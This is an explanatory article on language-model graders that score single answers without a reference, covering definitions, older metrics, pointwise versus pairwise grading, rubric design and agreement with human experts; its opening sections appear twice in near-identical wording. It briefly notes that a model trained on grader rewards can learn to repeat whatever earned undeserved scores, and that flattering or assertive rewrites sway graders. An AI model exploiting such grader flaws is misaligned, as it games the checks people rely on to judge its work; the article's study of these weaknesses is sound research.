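# Grading single answers with a language model and no reference answer: how it is done and how far it agrees with human experts

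## What a reference-free, single-response grader is

A reference-free, single-response grader is a language model that scores one answer to a question without seeing a correct answer or a competing answer. Developers use these graders to score the output of other language models when a doctor, lawyer or teacher would otherwise have to read every answer. The usual justification is that the grader's scores correlated with those of human experts on some sample of answers.

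Take a single case. A patient asks a chatbot: "I forgot my blood pressure tablet this morning. Should I take two tomorrow?" The chatbot answers: "No, don't take two at once. Take the missed tablet as soon as you remember. If your next dose is nearly due, skip the missed one and carry on as normal." A second language model receives the question, the answer and this scale:

- 5: Accurate and safe, and covers everything the patient needs.
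- 4: Accurate and safe, with a minor omission.
- 3: Accurate and safe, but leaves out something important.
- 2: Contains an error that could mislead the patient.
- 1: Dangerous.

The second model replies "4".

That second model is the **grader** (papers also call it a judge, autorater or autograder). The chatbot's answer is the **response**, and the question and response together make one **item**. The scale is a **rubric**, which consists of the written criteria and a description of what each score means. A pharmacist might give the same item a 3 because the answer doesn't tell the patient what to do if this keeps happening. That 3 is an **expert score**. When several pharmacists score the item, the expert score can be the average of their scores or a score they agree on.

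Real grading prompts look much like this one, only longer. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* open by telling the model that it is an expert evaluator. They then define the quality being graded, describe the score levels, list steps to follow, and end with slots for the user's prompt and the response. The model must give an explanation as well as a rating. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study of how carefully models reason about cause and effect, limited the grader to 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that it would return only a single digit from 0 to 3. A prompt can also omit the rubric, as in one baseline from *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), which just tells a model to rate a response on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10.

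### What the grader doesn't get to see

A **reference answer** is an answer that someone knows or takes to be correct. If the pharmacist wrote a correct reply to the question about the tablet and the prompt included it, the grader would have a reference answer. Grading without one is **reference-free**.

Whether a grader uses a reference is separate from whether it compares two responses. **Pointwise** grading scores one response by itself on a fixed scale, and **pairwise** grading decides which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Either kind can be done with or without a reference, though people often confuse the two distinctions. Google Cloud has a pairwise template for coherence in which the model answers "A", "B" or "SAME" without a reference. Pointwise graders can also use a reference. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026)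 describes one that scores a response from 0 to 5 by how well it covers the teaching points in an expert's answer, and the graders in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) mark a student's solution against a reference solution. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, makes pointwise, reference-free grading the default, and RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* uses the word "autograder" for exactly this combination.

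A reference-free grader may still see the source text, which is easily confused with a reference. If the task is to summarise a news article, the grader can hardly tell whether the summary is faithful without reading the article, so the prompt includes it. The article is the material being summarised, whereas a reference would be a finished summary of it. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) writes a reference-based score as M(x, ŷ, y*) and a reference-free score as M(x, ŷ), where x is the input, ŷ the response and y* the reference.

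Google Cloud's summary grader is a practical example of this. It receives the source text and gives the lowest score, 1, to a summary that isn't grounded in it. To turn it into a reference-based grader, the user adds a slot for a reference summary and a new criterion, agreement with that reference. A summary that is faithful, concise and fluent but differs from the reference then scores 4 instead of 5.

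Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* uses "ground truth" both for the source text in a grounding check and for the reference answer in a word-matching check. Checking what the prompt contains is therefore a safer way to tell whether a grader is reference-free than relying on the term.

The remaining borderline case is the rubric. If the pharmacist adds "must tell the patient not to take a double dose", the rubric contains part of the right answer. Researchers still usually call this reference-free because no complete answer is present, but it differs from asking for a score on general helpfulness. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, sorts grading methods by what the grade is based on, and separates criteria for one particular task from general criteria and from reference answers. That seems to me the right way to classify them, because two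 graders can both be reference-free even though one has had far more expert help.

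## What a reference-free, single-response grader is

A reference-free, single-response grader is a language model that scores one answer to a question without a correct answer to check it against or another answer to compare it with. Developers use such graders to score the output of other language models when a doctor, lawyer or teacher would otherwise have to read every answer. They usually justify this by pointing out that the model's scores correlated with human experts' scores on some sample.

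Take a single case. A patient asks a chatbot: "I forgot my blood pressure tablet this morning. Should I take two tomorrow?" The chatbot answers: "No, don't take two at once. Take the missed tablet as soon as you remember. If your next dose is nearly due, skip the missed one and carry on as normal." A second language model receives the question, the answer and this scale:

- 5: Accurate and safe, and covers everything the patient needs.
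- 4: Accurate and safe, with a minor omission.
- 3: Accurate and safe, but leaves out something important.
- 2: Contains an error that could mislead the patient.
- 1: Dangerous.

The second model replies "4".

That second model is the grader (papers also call it a judge, autorater or autograder). The chatbot's answer is the response, and the question and response together make one item. The scale is a rubric, which consists of written criteria and a description of what each score means. A pharmacist might give the same item a 3 because the response doesn't tell the patient what to do if this keeps happening. That 3 is an expert score, and when several pharmacists score the item, the expert score can be their average or the score they agree on.

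Real grading prompts are much like this one but longer. Those in Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* begin with a statement that the model is an expert evaluator. They then define the quality being graded, describe the score levels, list steps to follow and end with slots for the user's prompt and the response. The model has to give an explanation as well as a rating. Other graders give only a number. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study of how carefully models reason about cause and effect, the grader could produce at most 10 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so that it would return a single digit from 0 to 3. A grader can also work without a rubric. In one baseline in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), a model just rates a response on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10.

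### What the grader doesn't get to see

A reference answer is one that someone knows or believes to be correct. If the pharmacist wrote a model reply to the question about the tablet and the prompt included it, the grader would be using a reference answer. Grading without one is called reference-free.

A grader can be pointwise or pairwise, with or without a reference answer. Pointwise grading scores one response by itself on a fixed scale, and pairwise grading decides which of two responses to the same prompt is better. People often confuse this distinction with whether the grader has a reference. Google Cloud, for example, has a pairwise template for coherence in which the model answers "A", "B" or "SAME" without a reference. Conversely, *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) describes a pointwise grader that uses a reference, scoring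 each response from 0 to 5 by how well it covers the teaching points in an expert's answer. The graders in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) are also pointwise and mark a student's solution against a reference solution. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, uses pointwise, reference-free grading by default, and RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* uses the word "autograder" for a grader of this kind.

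A reference-free grader can be given the source text, which is easily mistaken for a reference. If the task is to summarise a news article, the prompt includes the article because a grader can hardly tell whether the summary is faithful without reading it. The article is the material the summariser worked from, while a reference would be somebody's finished summary. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) defines a reference-free score as a function M(x, ŷ) of the input x and the response ŷ, and a reference-based score as M(x, ŷ, y*), where y* is the reference.

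Google Cloud's summary grader scores one summary at a time without a reference answer. It reads the source text and gives the lowest score, 1, to a summary that isn't grounded in that text. A user can make it reference-based by adding a slot for a reference summary and a criterion for agreement with that reference. A summary that is faithful, concise and fluent but differs from the reference then drops from 5 to 4.

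Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* uses "ground truth" both for the source text in a grounding check and for the reference answer in a word-matching check, so it is safer to look at what the prompt contains than to rely on the terminology.

A rubric can also contain part of the right answer, as when the pharmacist adds "must tell the patient not to take a double dose". Researchers still usually call this reference-free because no complete answer is present, but it is very different from asking for a score on general helpfulness. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, sorts grading methods by what the grade is based on, and separates task-specific criteria from both general criteria and reference answers. This distinction matters when comparing results, because one reference-free grader can have had far more expert help than another.

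### From counting shared words to asking for a score

For a long time, most automatic grading compared a text with a reference. BLEU (2002) became the standard measure for machine translation, and ROUGE (2004) became the standard for summarisation. Both count the words or short runs of words that the text shares with the reference.

The simplest version, ROUGE-1, can be calculated as the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. If the reference is "Do not take two tablets together", the response "Never double the dose" shares none of its six words and scores 0. The response "Do take two tablets together" shares five and scores 0.83, although it gives the opposite advice. Extra references with different wording make a correct paraphrase less likely to score low, but somebody has to write them. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for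 Text Generation*, point out that it is hard to collect enough references for open-ended tasks such as dialogue and storytelling.

Researchers therefore looked for ways to do without. Some trained models to predict human scores directly from the input and the output. Others used probability. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, so it can also measure how likely it would have been to write a given text. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, built a general-purpose grader on this idea. They gave the model an instruction, such as to generate a fluent and grammatical summary of an article, and then computed how probable the existing summary was as a continuation:

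GPTScore = Σ w_t log p(h_t | h_<t, T)

Here h_t is the token at position t, h_<t is everything before it, T is the prompt with the task, the quality of interest and the article, and w_t is a weight, which the researchers set equal for all tokens. If a three-token response had probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the logarithms would be −0.69, −0.92 and −2.30, and their average −1.30. Scores closer to zero mean more probable text. The method assumes that the model would have been likely to produce good text under that instruction, and uses this probability as the score instead of asking the model for a rating.

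GPTScore worked better than counting shared words on at least some qualities. Fu and colleagues compared scores with human ratings using the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores put the items in the same order. For the factual consistency of news summaries, ROUGE-1 reached 0.208, while GPTScore with instructions averaged 0.414 across 19 models. On a different dataset, where human raters judged how much of a reference summary's content the response covered, ROUGE-1 scored higher, 0.464 to 0.398. This is unsurprising, because ROUGE-1 measures overlap with a reference, which is close to what the raters were judging.

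Work on translation had already shown a problem with this assumption. Deutsch and colleagues examined a metric that scores a translation by its probability under a translation model. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but just has quite a hangover. The word for hangover, *Kater*, also means tomcat. The human translation scored −1.6, while a version in which the man has "only one powerful cat" got a better score, −0.4. They argued that a metric with access only to the input and the output is in effect another text generator, and so favours text that resembles its own output. They recommended using such metrics to diagnose models, not to measure progress. Their argument was about earlier metrics, but prompted graders also work from the input and the output, so changing the scoring method doesn't by itself remove the concern.

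In 2023 researchers began asking chat models for a score directly. In *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT to rate summaries on one named quality at a time, from 0 to 100 or with one to five stars, and extracted the number from its reply with simple rules. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, the 0-to-100 version without a reference averaged a Spearman correlation of 0.425 over four qualities, compared with 0.192 for ROUGE-1 and 0.385 for the best of the older metrics. Adding a human reference to the prompt lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.402, so the reference didn't help here, though the grader was also given the article. A correlation of 0.425 is still far too low to treat the grader as interchangeable with a person. G-Eval, also from 2023, refined how a model's output is turned into a number.

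### Where these graders are in use, and why

As of 2026, open-ended benchmarks depend heavily on these graders. The UK AI Security Institute's implementation of the medical benchmark *HealthBench* contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria from medical experts, and a judge model scores the responses. Companies also use graders to monitor products after launch. Google Cloud's evaluation service can take samples from production logs, where nobody has written correct answers to users' questions.

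Single-response graders are also used in safety testing. Google Cloud offers a pointwise safety grader with only two scores, safe and unsafe. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a grader for tests of whether models have biological knowledge that could also help someone do harm. They concluded that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study.

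Graders also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score well. A program can often check an answer in mathematics or code, but not an essay or a piece of advice. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) used automatically generated rubrics to train a small model on health questions, and the model performed 4.5% better than with rubrics from the strongest competing generator. Grading errors distort a benchmark's results, but they do more harm in training because the model can learn to repeat whatever earned an undeserved score.

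The most obvious reason to use such a grader is that experts are expensive and take time. For *iRULER* (2026), a study of feedback on writing, two English tutors each rated 60 short essays within a day for $70.50. Suitable experts were so hard to find that the researchers checked only one of their writing tasks this way, and only half of its essays. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) had its grader mark every project ten times to test how consistent the marks were, which few people would agree to do by hand. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes simple rubric-based graders as orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than even non-expert human graders.

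The other reason is that many questions have no single right answer. Under German examination law, as Nagl describes it, an examiner may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong just because it differs from the expected one. A grader that compares every answer with one model answer is badly suited to this rule. Experts also disagree about grades. When 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 mock law exams, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale.

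### When the number can stand in for an expert's

None of these reasons shows that the "4" is right or that a pharmacist would give the same score. That leaves the question of when the grader's score can replace the expert's.

Most studies report a correlation or an agreement rate. A correlation describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. An agreement rate is the share of items on which the grader and the expert give the same score. If the grader always scored one point above the pharmacist, the correlation would be perfect and the agreement rate would be zero. A developer could still use such a grader to find out which of two chatbots is better, but it would be a poor way to decide whether either one is good enough for patients.

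Published agreement figures vary widely. In *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark of advice on privacy, safety and security, the grader's scores correlated at 0.85 with the researchers' own. But the researchers had revised the grading prompt until the correlation stopped improving, so it may be lower on new questions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* reports 90% agreement and no disagreement larger than one point, but it compared the grader with only one expert, the study's author.

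*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), a study of a small model that offers people hints, is at the other end. Two reference-free rubrics applied to the same 199 outputs gave scores that correlated at only 0.127. One of them also preferred hints the model wrote without access to its memory, while human evaluators preferred hints that drew on it. The researchers dropped that rubric from their conclusions, which they would have had much less reason to do without the human evaluation.

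Even high agreement may not be enough. Nagl argues that an exam grade has to apply a stated standard and come with reasons, and that matching an examiner's number doesn't guarantee either. Nagl would accept a carefully built grader for practice feedback and benchmarks, but only as an assistant where the grade counts. Similarly, the developers of *MATRI* (2026), a health assistant for expectant and new mothers, use the grader's scores mainly to compare versions during development and leave the final assessment of safety-critical behaviour to clinicians.

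## Choosing between scoring one response and comparing two

A developer who wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one can score each version's responses separately (pointwise grading) or compare them in pairs (pairwise grading). One reason to prefer comparing dates from 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a value on one thing alone. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes how this idea later spread to essay marking. When language models do the grading, pairwise grading did better in some experiments and pointwise grading in others, partly because the researchers measured different things.

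### What the result is good for

The developer needs a score for each answer to apply a threshold, for example if the pharmacist decides that no answer scoring below 4 should reach a patient.

Comparisons can be turned into numbers, but not into an absolute level. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response i a strength z_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

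A response with strength 2 should beat one with strength 1 about 73% of the time. Strengths of 12 and 11 also give 73%, so the model can show how the responses rank and how far apart they are, but not whether any of them is good. Nagl objects to marking law exams by comparison on similar grounds.

### What it costs

Scoring n responses to a prompt takes n calls to the grader. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or twice that if the grader sees each pair in both orders. If it sees each pair only once, comparing two responses takes one call and scoring them takes two. Four responses take six calls to compare and four to score, and 20 responses take 190 to compare and 20 to score.

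Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, rejected pairwise grading because it requires many more model calls. They tested 21 models on 3,343 prompts. Scoring each response once takes 70,203 calls, while comparing every pair of responses to the same prompt once takes 702,030.

Comparing only a sample of pairs reduces the computation needed. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, which form about 6.1 million possible pairs. Human judgments on only 38,348 of these pairs were enough to place every statement on a scale. That is still about 11 comparisons per statement, and each call is longer because it includes two texts. In a test with four candidates per prompt, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that comparing used 2.4 times as many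 tokens as scoring but only 1.5 times as many calls.

### Which biases come with it

When a grader compares two answers, its verdict can depend on their order, a problem that doesn't arise when it scores a single answer. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had graders compare pairs of creative texts in both orders. Kimi-K2.6 gave contradictory verdicts on 10.6% of the pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7%. Running both orders stops either position from having an overall advantage, but it doesn't produce a useful verdict on a pair when the grader picks the same position both times.

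Style also influences a grader more when it compares two responses than when it scores each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the response a grader had ranked lower and asked a second model to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. The rewritten response then ranked above the other in about 35% of cases when the grader compared the two, and in 9% when it scored them separately.

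A grader that gave nearly everything the same score would also look steady in this test. A second test by Tripathi and colleagues shows that this wasn't the only reason the scores were steady. In it, some responses broke one or more formatting instructions. When the style was neutral, the grader recognised the better response in both formats. When the worse response sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed.

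Comparisons can also fail to produce a consistent order, as when a grader prefers A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Tripathi and colleagues found this in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Single scores always produce an order, but it may differ from the one the same grader would give by comparing responses. *TrustJudge* (2025) treats conflicts between scores and comparisons as a separate kind of inconsistency.

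The main weakness of single scores is that the standard behind them can vary. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models that correlated equally well with human essay scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Upgrading a grader to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a proposal grader was switched from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 with nothing else changed. The new version gave 93% of the proposals one and the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed.

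Someone tracking a chatbot over several months could easily mistake such a shift for a change in the chatbot. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this by periodically regrading a fixed set of items with human labels. Because the items stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the grader. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, regrading just 20 fixed essays caught four of five such shifts. A new version of the grader can also change pairwise verdicts, but if it is uniformly stricter, it marks both responses down equally and the winner stays the same.

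### What happened when researchers tried both

The strongest result for pairs comes from Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*. They collected 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties, and native speakers graded each response from 1 to 5 on a quality such as fluency or tone. Eight models then graded a test set of 1,766 pairs, either one response at a time or both side by side. In this "pairwise" setup, the model gave each response its own grade instead of naming a winner, as is usual in pairwise grading.

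The main measure was Macro-F1. For each of the five grades, F1 combines how often the grader is right when it gives that grade with how often it gives that grade to responses that deserve it. Macro-F1 is the average over the five grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. When the prompt contained no examples, grading the two responses side by side raised Macro-F1 for every model, by 6.3 to 12.4 percentage points. The largest gain was for Qwen3-4B, from 23.1 to 35.5. The researchers also used the grades to work out whether the first response had won, lost or tied. Agreement with humans on this rose from 37–45% to 50–59%, which is still weak.

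Licht and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They had five open models rate texts for one property, such as how much fear of immigration a survey answer expressed or how negative a campaign advertisement was, rather than for quality. The models either scored each text from 1 to 9 or picked the more extreme of two, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the picks into a scale. With five examples in the prompt, scoring texts one at a time matched or beat comparison on Spearman correlation with the human scale. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the correlations were 0.87 for scoring and 0.84 for comparison on immigration, 0.92 and 0.87 on advertisements, and 0.66 and 0.56 on grandstanding in Congress.

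This result depended on how the researchers read the score. They averaged the numbers from 1 to 9, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, a technique explained in a later section. When they took the number the model wrote instead, comparisons did better. Models tended to reuse a few numbers, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8.

Landesberg's experiment isolates this problem best, because GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs in both formats. It used only about 20 different values on the 0-to-100 scoring scale and gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared them directly, it called a tie in only 3.9%. Its scores agreed with the dataset's reference labels on 60.5% of pairs and its comparisons on 80.6%, counting an unresolved tie as half right. Landesberg doesn't say that people assigned those labels, so this isn't direct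 evidence about human experts.

Comparing pairs lost its advantage in a smaller test, where the grader had to find the best of four responses. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement over a random pick each format achieved. For GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, scoring achieved 26.2% and comparing all six pairs achieved 12.3%. For GPT-5, on 40 prompts, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. GPT-5's scores had achieved only 21% on the main set of 5,000 prompts, so the small test is probably not typical. Still, a format that works for two responses may not work for four.

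### Is the winner really better?

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested whether pairwise verdicts are reliable when the two responses are close in quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged pairs of good responses to 29 tasks. Each model compared every pair 50 times and scored each response 50 times from 1 to 10. The two responses' average scores differed by only 0.19 points with one grader and 0.36 with the other. The graders still usually named a winner, though they could have called a tie. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority verdict, and this share was above 20% for about a quarter of the tasks.

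The responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons exaggerate differences that barely exist, but the scores may instead have hidden a real difference, because there was little room at the top of the scale to separate the responses. Yagubyan had no human judgments of the same responses to show which explanation is right.

Other experiments suggest that scoring can hide real differences between responses and that comparing can produce a winner when neither response is better. Landesberg's data included 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response. Direct comparison named a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time, so the model could detect differences that the scores had hidden. Tripathi and colleagues used pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction, so neither deserved to win on that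 criterion. Scores tied in 85–93% of these pairs, but comparisons tied in only 2–7% and named a winner in the rest.

### Why the results differ

A detailed rubric helps a model more when it scores one response than when it compares two. In *MENLO*, adding a rubric raised Macro-F1 by an average of 4.3 points for single scores and about 1 point for comparisons. All eight models still did better comparing responses without a rubric than scoring them singly with a rubric, so the rubric's effect explains only a small part of the gap between the two methods.

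Examples in the prompt have a less consistent effect. Three graded examples raised pointwise Macro-F1 in *MENLO* by 1 to 8 points but barely changed how often the grader put the two responses in the right order. Licht and colleagues found that five examples improved the order substantially, especially for smaller models. They measured the order of texts across a whole collection, where many texts are far apart, while *MENLO* compared two answers to the same prompt.

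How the human labels were collected also matters. In the two main studies, each grading method did well against the other method's type of label, the reverse of what one would expect. Pointwise scoring did well against human comparisons in Licht and colleagues' study, while pairwise grading did better against human scores in *MENLO*. The *MENLO* result is probably due to its annotators seeing both responses together when they graded them. A good response can make the one beside it look worse, and only the pairwise grader was also given both responses.

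The treatment of ties can change a result by more than the choice of format does. In *MindTailor* (2026), two graders comparing emotional-support messages agreed 66% of the time when a tie counted as its own verdict, and 82% when the researchers left out every pair that either grader had called a tie. Pointwise grading is especially sensitive to this choice because it produces many ties. If Landesberg had counted only the pairs with different scores, pointwise agreement would have been 75.2% instead of 60.5%, not far below the 81.1% for comparisons.

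The long-form benchmark by Chen and colleagues covers pointwise, pairwise and listwise grading, where listwise means the grader ranks several responses at once. Each of its six datasets uses only one format, so the benchmark can't show which format is best. Without a rubric or reference, average accuracy was 0.42 and 0.55 for scoring two sets of research reports, 0.58 and 0.52 for comparing creative texts and medical reviews, and 0.55 and 0.58 for ranking scientific surveys on structure and content. None of these is much better than guessing between two responses. Adding a rubric raised accuracy on one of the sets of research reports from 0.55 to 0.71, a gain larger than the difference between any two formats.

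### When to use which

Pointwise grading is the natural choice for deciding whether a response is good enough, testing many systems, or keeping results comparable over time. Keeping results comparable also requires a fixed set of items for checking the grader. Pointwise grading is also safer when model developers could tailor responses to the grader. Tripathi and colleagues made the responses of three low-ranked models more assertive, and those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but much less in one based on scores.

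Pairwise grading makes more sense when a developer is choosing between two similar responses and single scores mostly tie, although neither format makes up for knowledge the grader lacks. When comparing pairs, the developer should show the grader both orders, allow ties, and not count a narrow or unstable win.

A developer can also get some of the benefit of comparison without comparing every pair, for example by scoring every response and comparing only those that tie. Wang, Gu and colleagues had a grader compare several models' answers to a question beforehand and turn the differences into weighted criteria, which it then used to score new answers one at a time. With DeepSeek-R1 as the grader, accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. It reached 70% when the prompt also included a baseline answer with its evaluation, though the grader was then no longer judging each response entirely in isolation.

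## Writing the rubric and choosing the grader model

In the long-form tests by Chen and colleagues, adding a rubric to the prompt could raise accuracy more than changing the format did. The contents of the prompt and the grader model are therefore still important choices for a developer who has decided to score single responses.

### The parts of a grading prompt

A typical prompt has five parts: the task, the criteria, a description of each score, the item to be graded and the output format. Only the item changes from one call to the next. For the question about the missed tablet, the task is to grade advice to a patient, the criteria are accuracy, safety and completeness, and the score descriptions are the five lines of the scale. The output format might be one sentence of explanation followed by a whole number from 1 to 5.

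In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) measured how much grading criteria and a reference answer contribute by removing them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B graded responses to nine kinds of task, for which people had written detailed criteria. With both the criteria and a reference answer, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.666. Without the reference the correlation was 0.638, and without either it was 0.487. Criteria thus added 0.151 when there was no reference, twice the 0.075 they added when there was one. They helped the weaker Llama model even more, raising its correlation without a reference from 0.346 to 0.581.

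The score descriptions mattered less. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation, though describing all five did almost as well. A developer who withholds answers scoring below 4 from patients still has a reason to describe the middle scores, because otherwise the rubric doesn't define a 3 or a 4.

The output format determines whether the grader writes an explanation before its score. When GPT-4o had criteria but no reference, explaining first barely changed the correlation (0.638 with an explanation and 0.641 without). When it had neither, explaining first raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. On a second dataset, which contained deliberately misleading answers, explaining first made repeated scores much more consistent when there was no reference.

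An older result seems to contradict the finding that criteria matter. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave models three reference-free prompts. The first asked only for a quality score, the second named a criterion such as "fluency", and the third, a full rubric, also defined the criterion and described each score. Averaged over eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human scores was 0.414, 0.468 and 0.469 respectively, so the full rubric did almost no better than naming the criterion. The full rubric raised Llama 3 8B's correlation from 0.294 to 0.352 but lowered Phi-3's from 0.367 to 0.334.

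The two studies probably differ because of what their criteria contained. Many of the criteria in the 2024 study were qualities that a model already associates with good writing, while Yamauchi and colleagues used criteria written for the individual task. A rubric seems to help most when it includes criteria the model wouldn't otherwise apply. Murugadoss and colleagues also found larger gains from the full rubric on less ordinary material, such as one collection of stories for which the average correlation rose from 0.273 to 0.340.

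### Five ways to organise the criteria

RAND compared five ways of turning a human rubric into a grader:

- Single rubric: one call with the experts' own rubric, which returns one overall score.
- Checklist: one call for each item on a list, such as "tells the patient not to take a double dose". Each call returns 0 or 1, and the total is the score.
- Weighted tree: a model splits the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, the grader scores each one, and a formula combines the results using weights.
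- Rewritten rubric: a model expands the original with an expert persona, stricter decision rules, examples and instructions for unusual cases.
- Optimised prompt: a program called DSPy tries different instructions and examples and keeps the version with the lowest error on a set of graded responses.

The five grader models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. They graded 235 essays by school students, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, 70 records of AI agents carrying out a biology task on a computer, and 596 responses to harmful requests. Humans had already scored all of them, and RAND treated those scores as correct.

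The measure was normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the grader's score and the expert score, as a fraction of the scale's width, so lower is better. If the grader gives the advice about the tablet a 4 and the pharmacist gives it a 3, the scores differ by one point on a scale four points wide, and the error is 0.25. The table shows the results for a large model and a small one. The "criteria split up" column shows results for the weighted tree on essays and harmful requests, and for the checklist on the two biology benchmarks.

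| Benchmark and grader | Single rubric | Criteria split up | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Essays, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Biology questions, GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| Biology questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| Biology agents, GPT-4.1 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |
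| Biology agents, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.188 |
| Harmful requests, GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.437 | 0.153 |

The single rubric had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 15 of the 20 pairings of five models with four benchmarks. The clearest exception was the biology questions, where the checklist cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. The checklist also helped the two "mini" models a little, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse with it. RAND suggests that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once, and recommends the single rubric by default.

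RAND's best-known figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, shows the benefit of using a better grader model. RAND attributes the reduction to the single rubric, but the weaker models in the comparison, GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus (an open model trained specially for grading), also used that rubric. The effect of organising the criteria differently is shown in the table.

RAND also ran a small human pilot. Three administrative assistants with no special expertise in writing graded 47 essays each, with an average error of 0.159. GPT-4o's error with the single rubric was 0.119 and Prometheus 2's was 0.286. Each assistant took about five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 graded the same number of essays in 10 seconds for 19 cents. On the biology questions, three research assistants had an error of 0.187 and GPT-4.1 had 0.120, but the difference wasn't statistically significant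 once RAND controlled for who was grading. The pilot had only three people per benchmark, so it is weak evidence about non-experts in general, and it doesn't show whether a model could replace the experts.

### Why the elaborate methods did badly

The rewritten essay rubric rates five dimensions from 1 to 6, but its rules for combining those ratings into a score leave a gap and overlap. An essay at level 3 on every dimension doesn't meet the rule for any score, because a 4 requires at least level 4 on the first three dimensions and a 3 requires at least one dimension at level 2. Every essay that meets the rule for a 2 also meets the rule for a 1. Yet GPT-4.1 graded essays about as accurately with this rubric as with the original, which suggests that it wasn't applying the rules literally.

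With the rewritten rubric, four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 on harmful requests. With the optimised prompt, four had an error of 0.188 on the records of biology agents. Such close matches are unlikely to be chance, so these prompts may have led the models to give nearly every item the same score.

RAND blames the failure of the optimised prompts on synthetic data. To avoid using up scarce expert scores, it had GPT-4.1 write responses meant to deserve a particular score, and kept only those that a second model, o4-mini, graded with that score. This filter probably removed many borderline responses, which are the hardest to grade. The weighted tree also did worse on real data. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, a tree of the size RAND chose had an error of 0.090 on synthetic essays and 0.142 on real ones.

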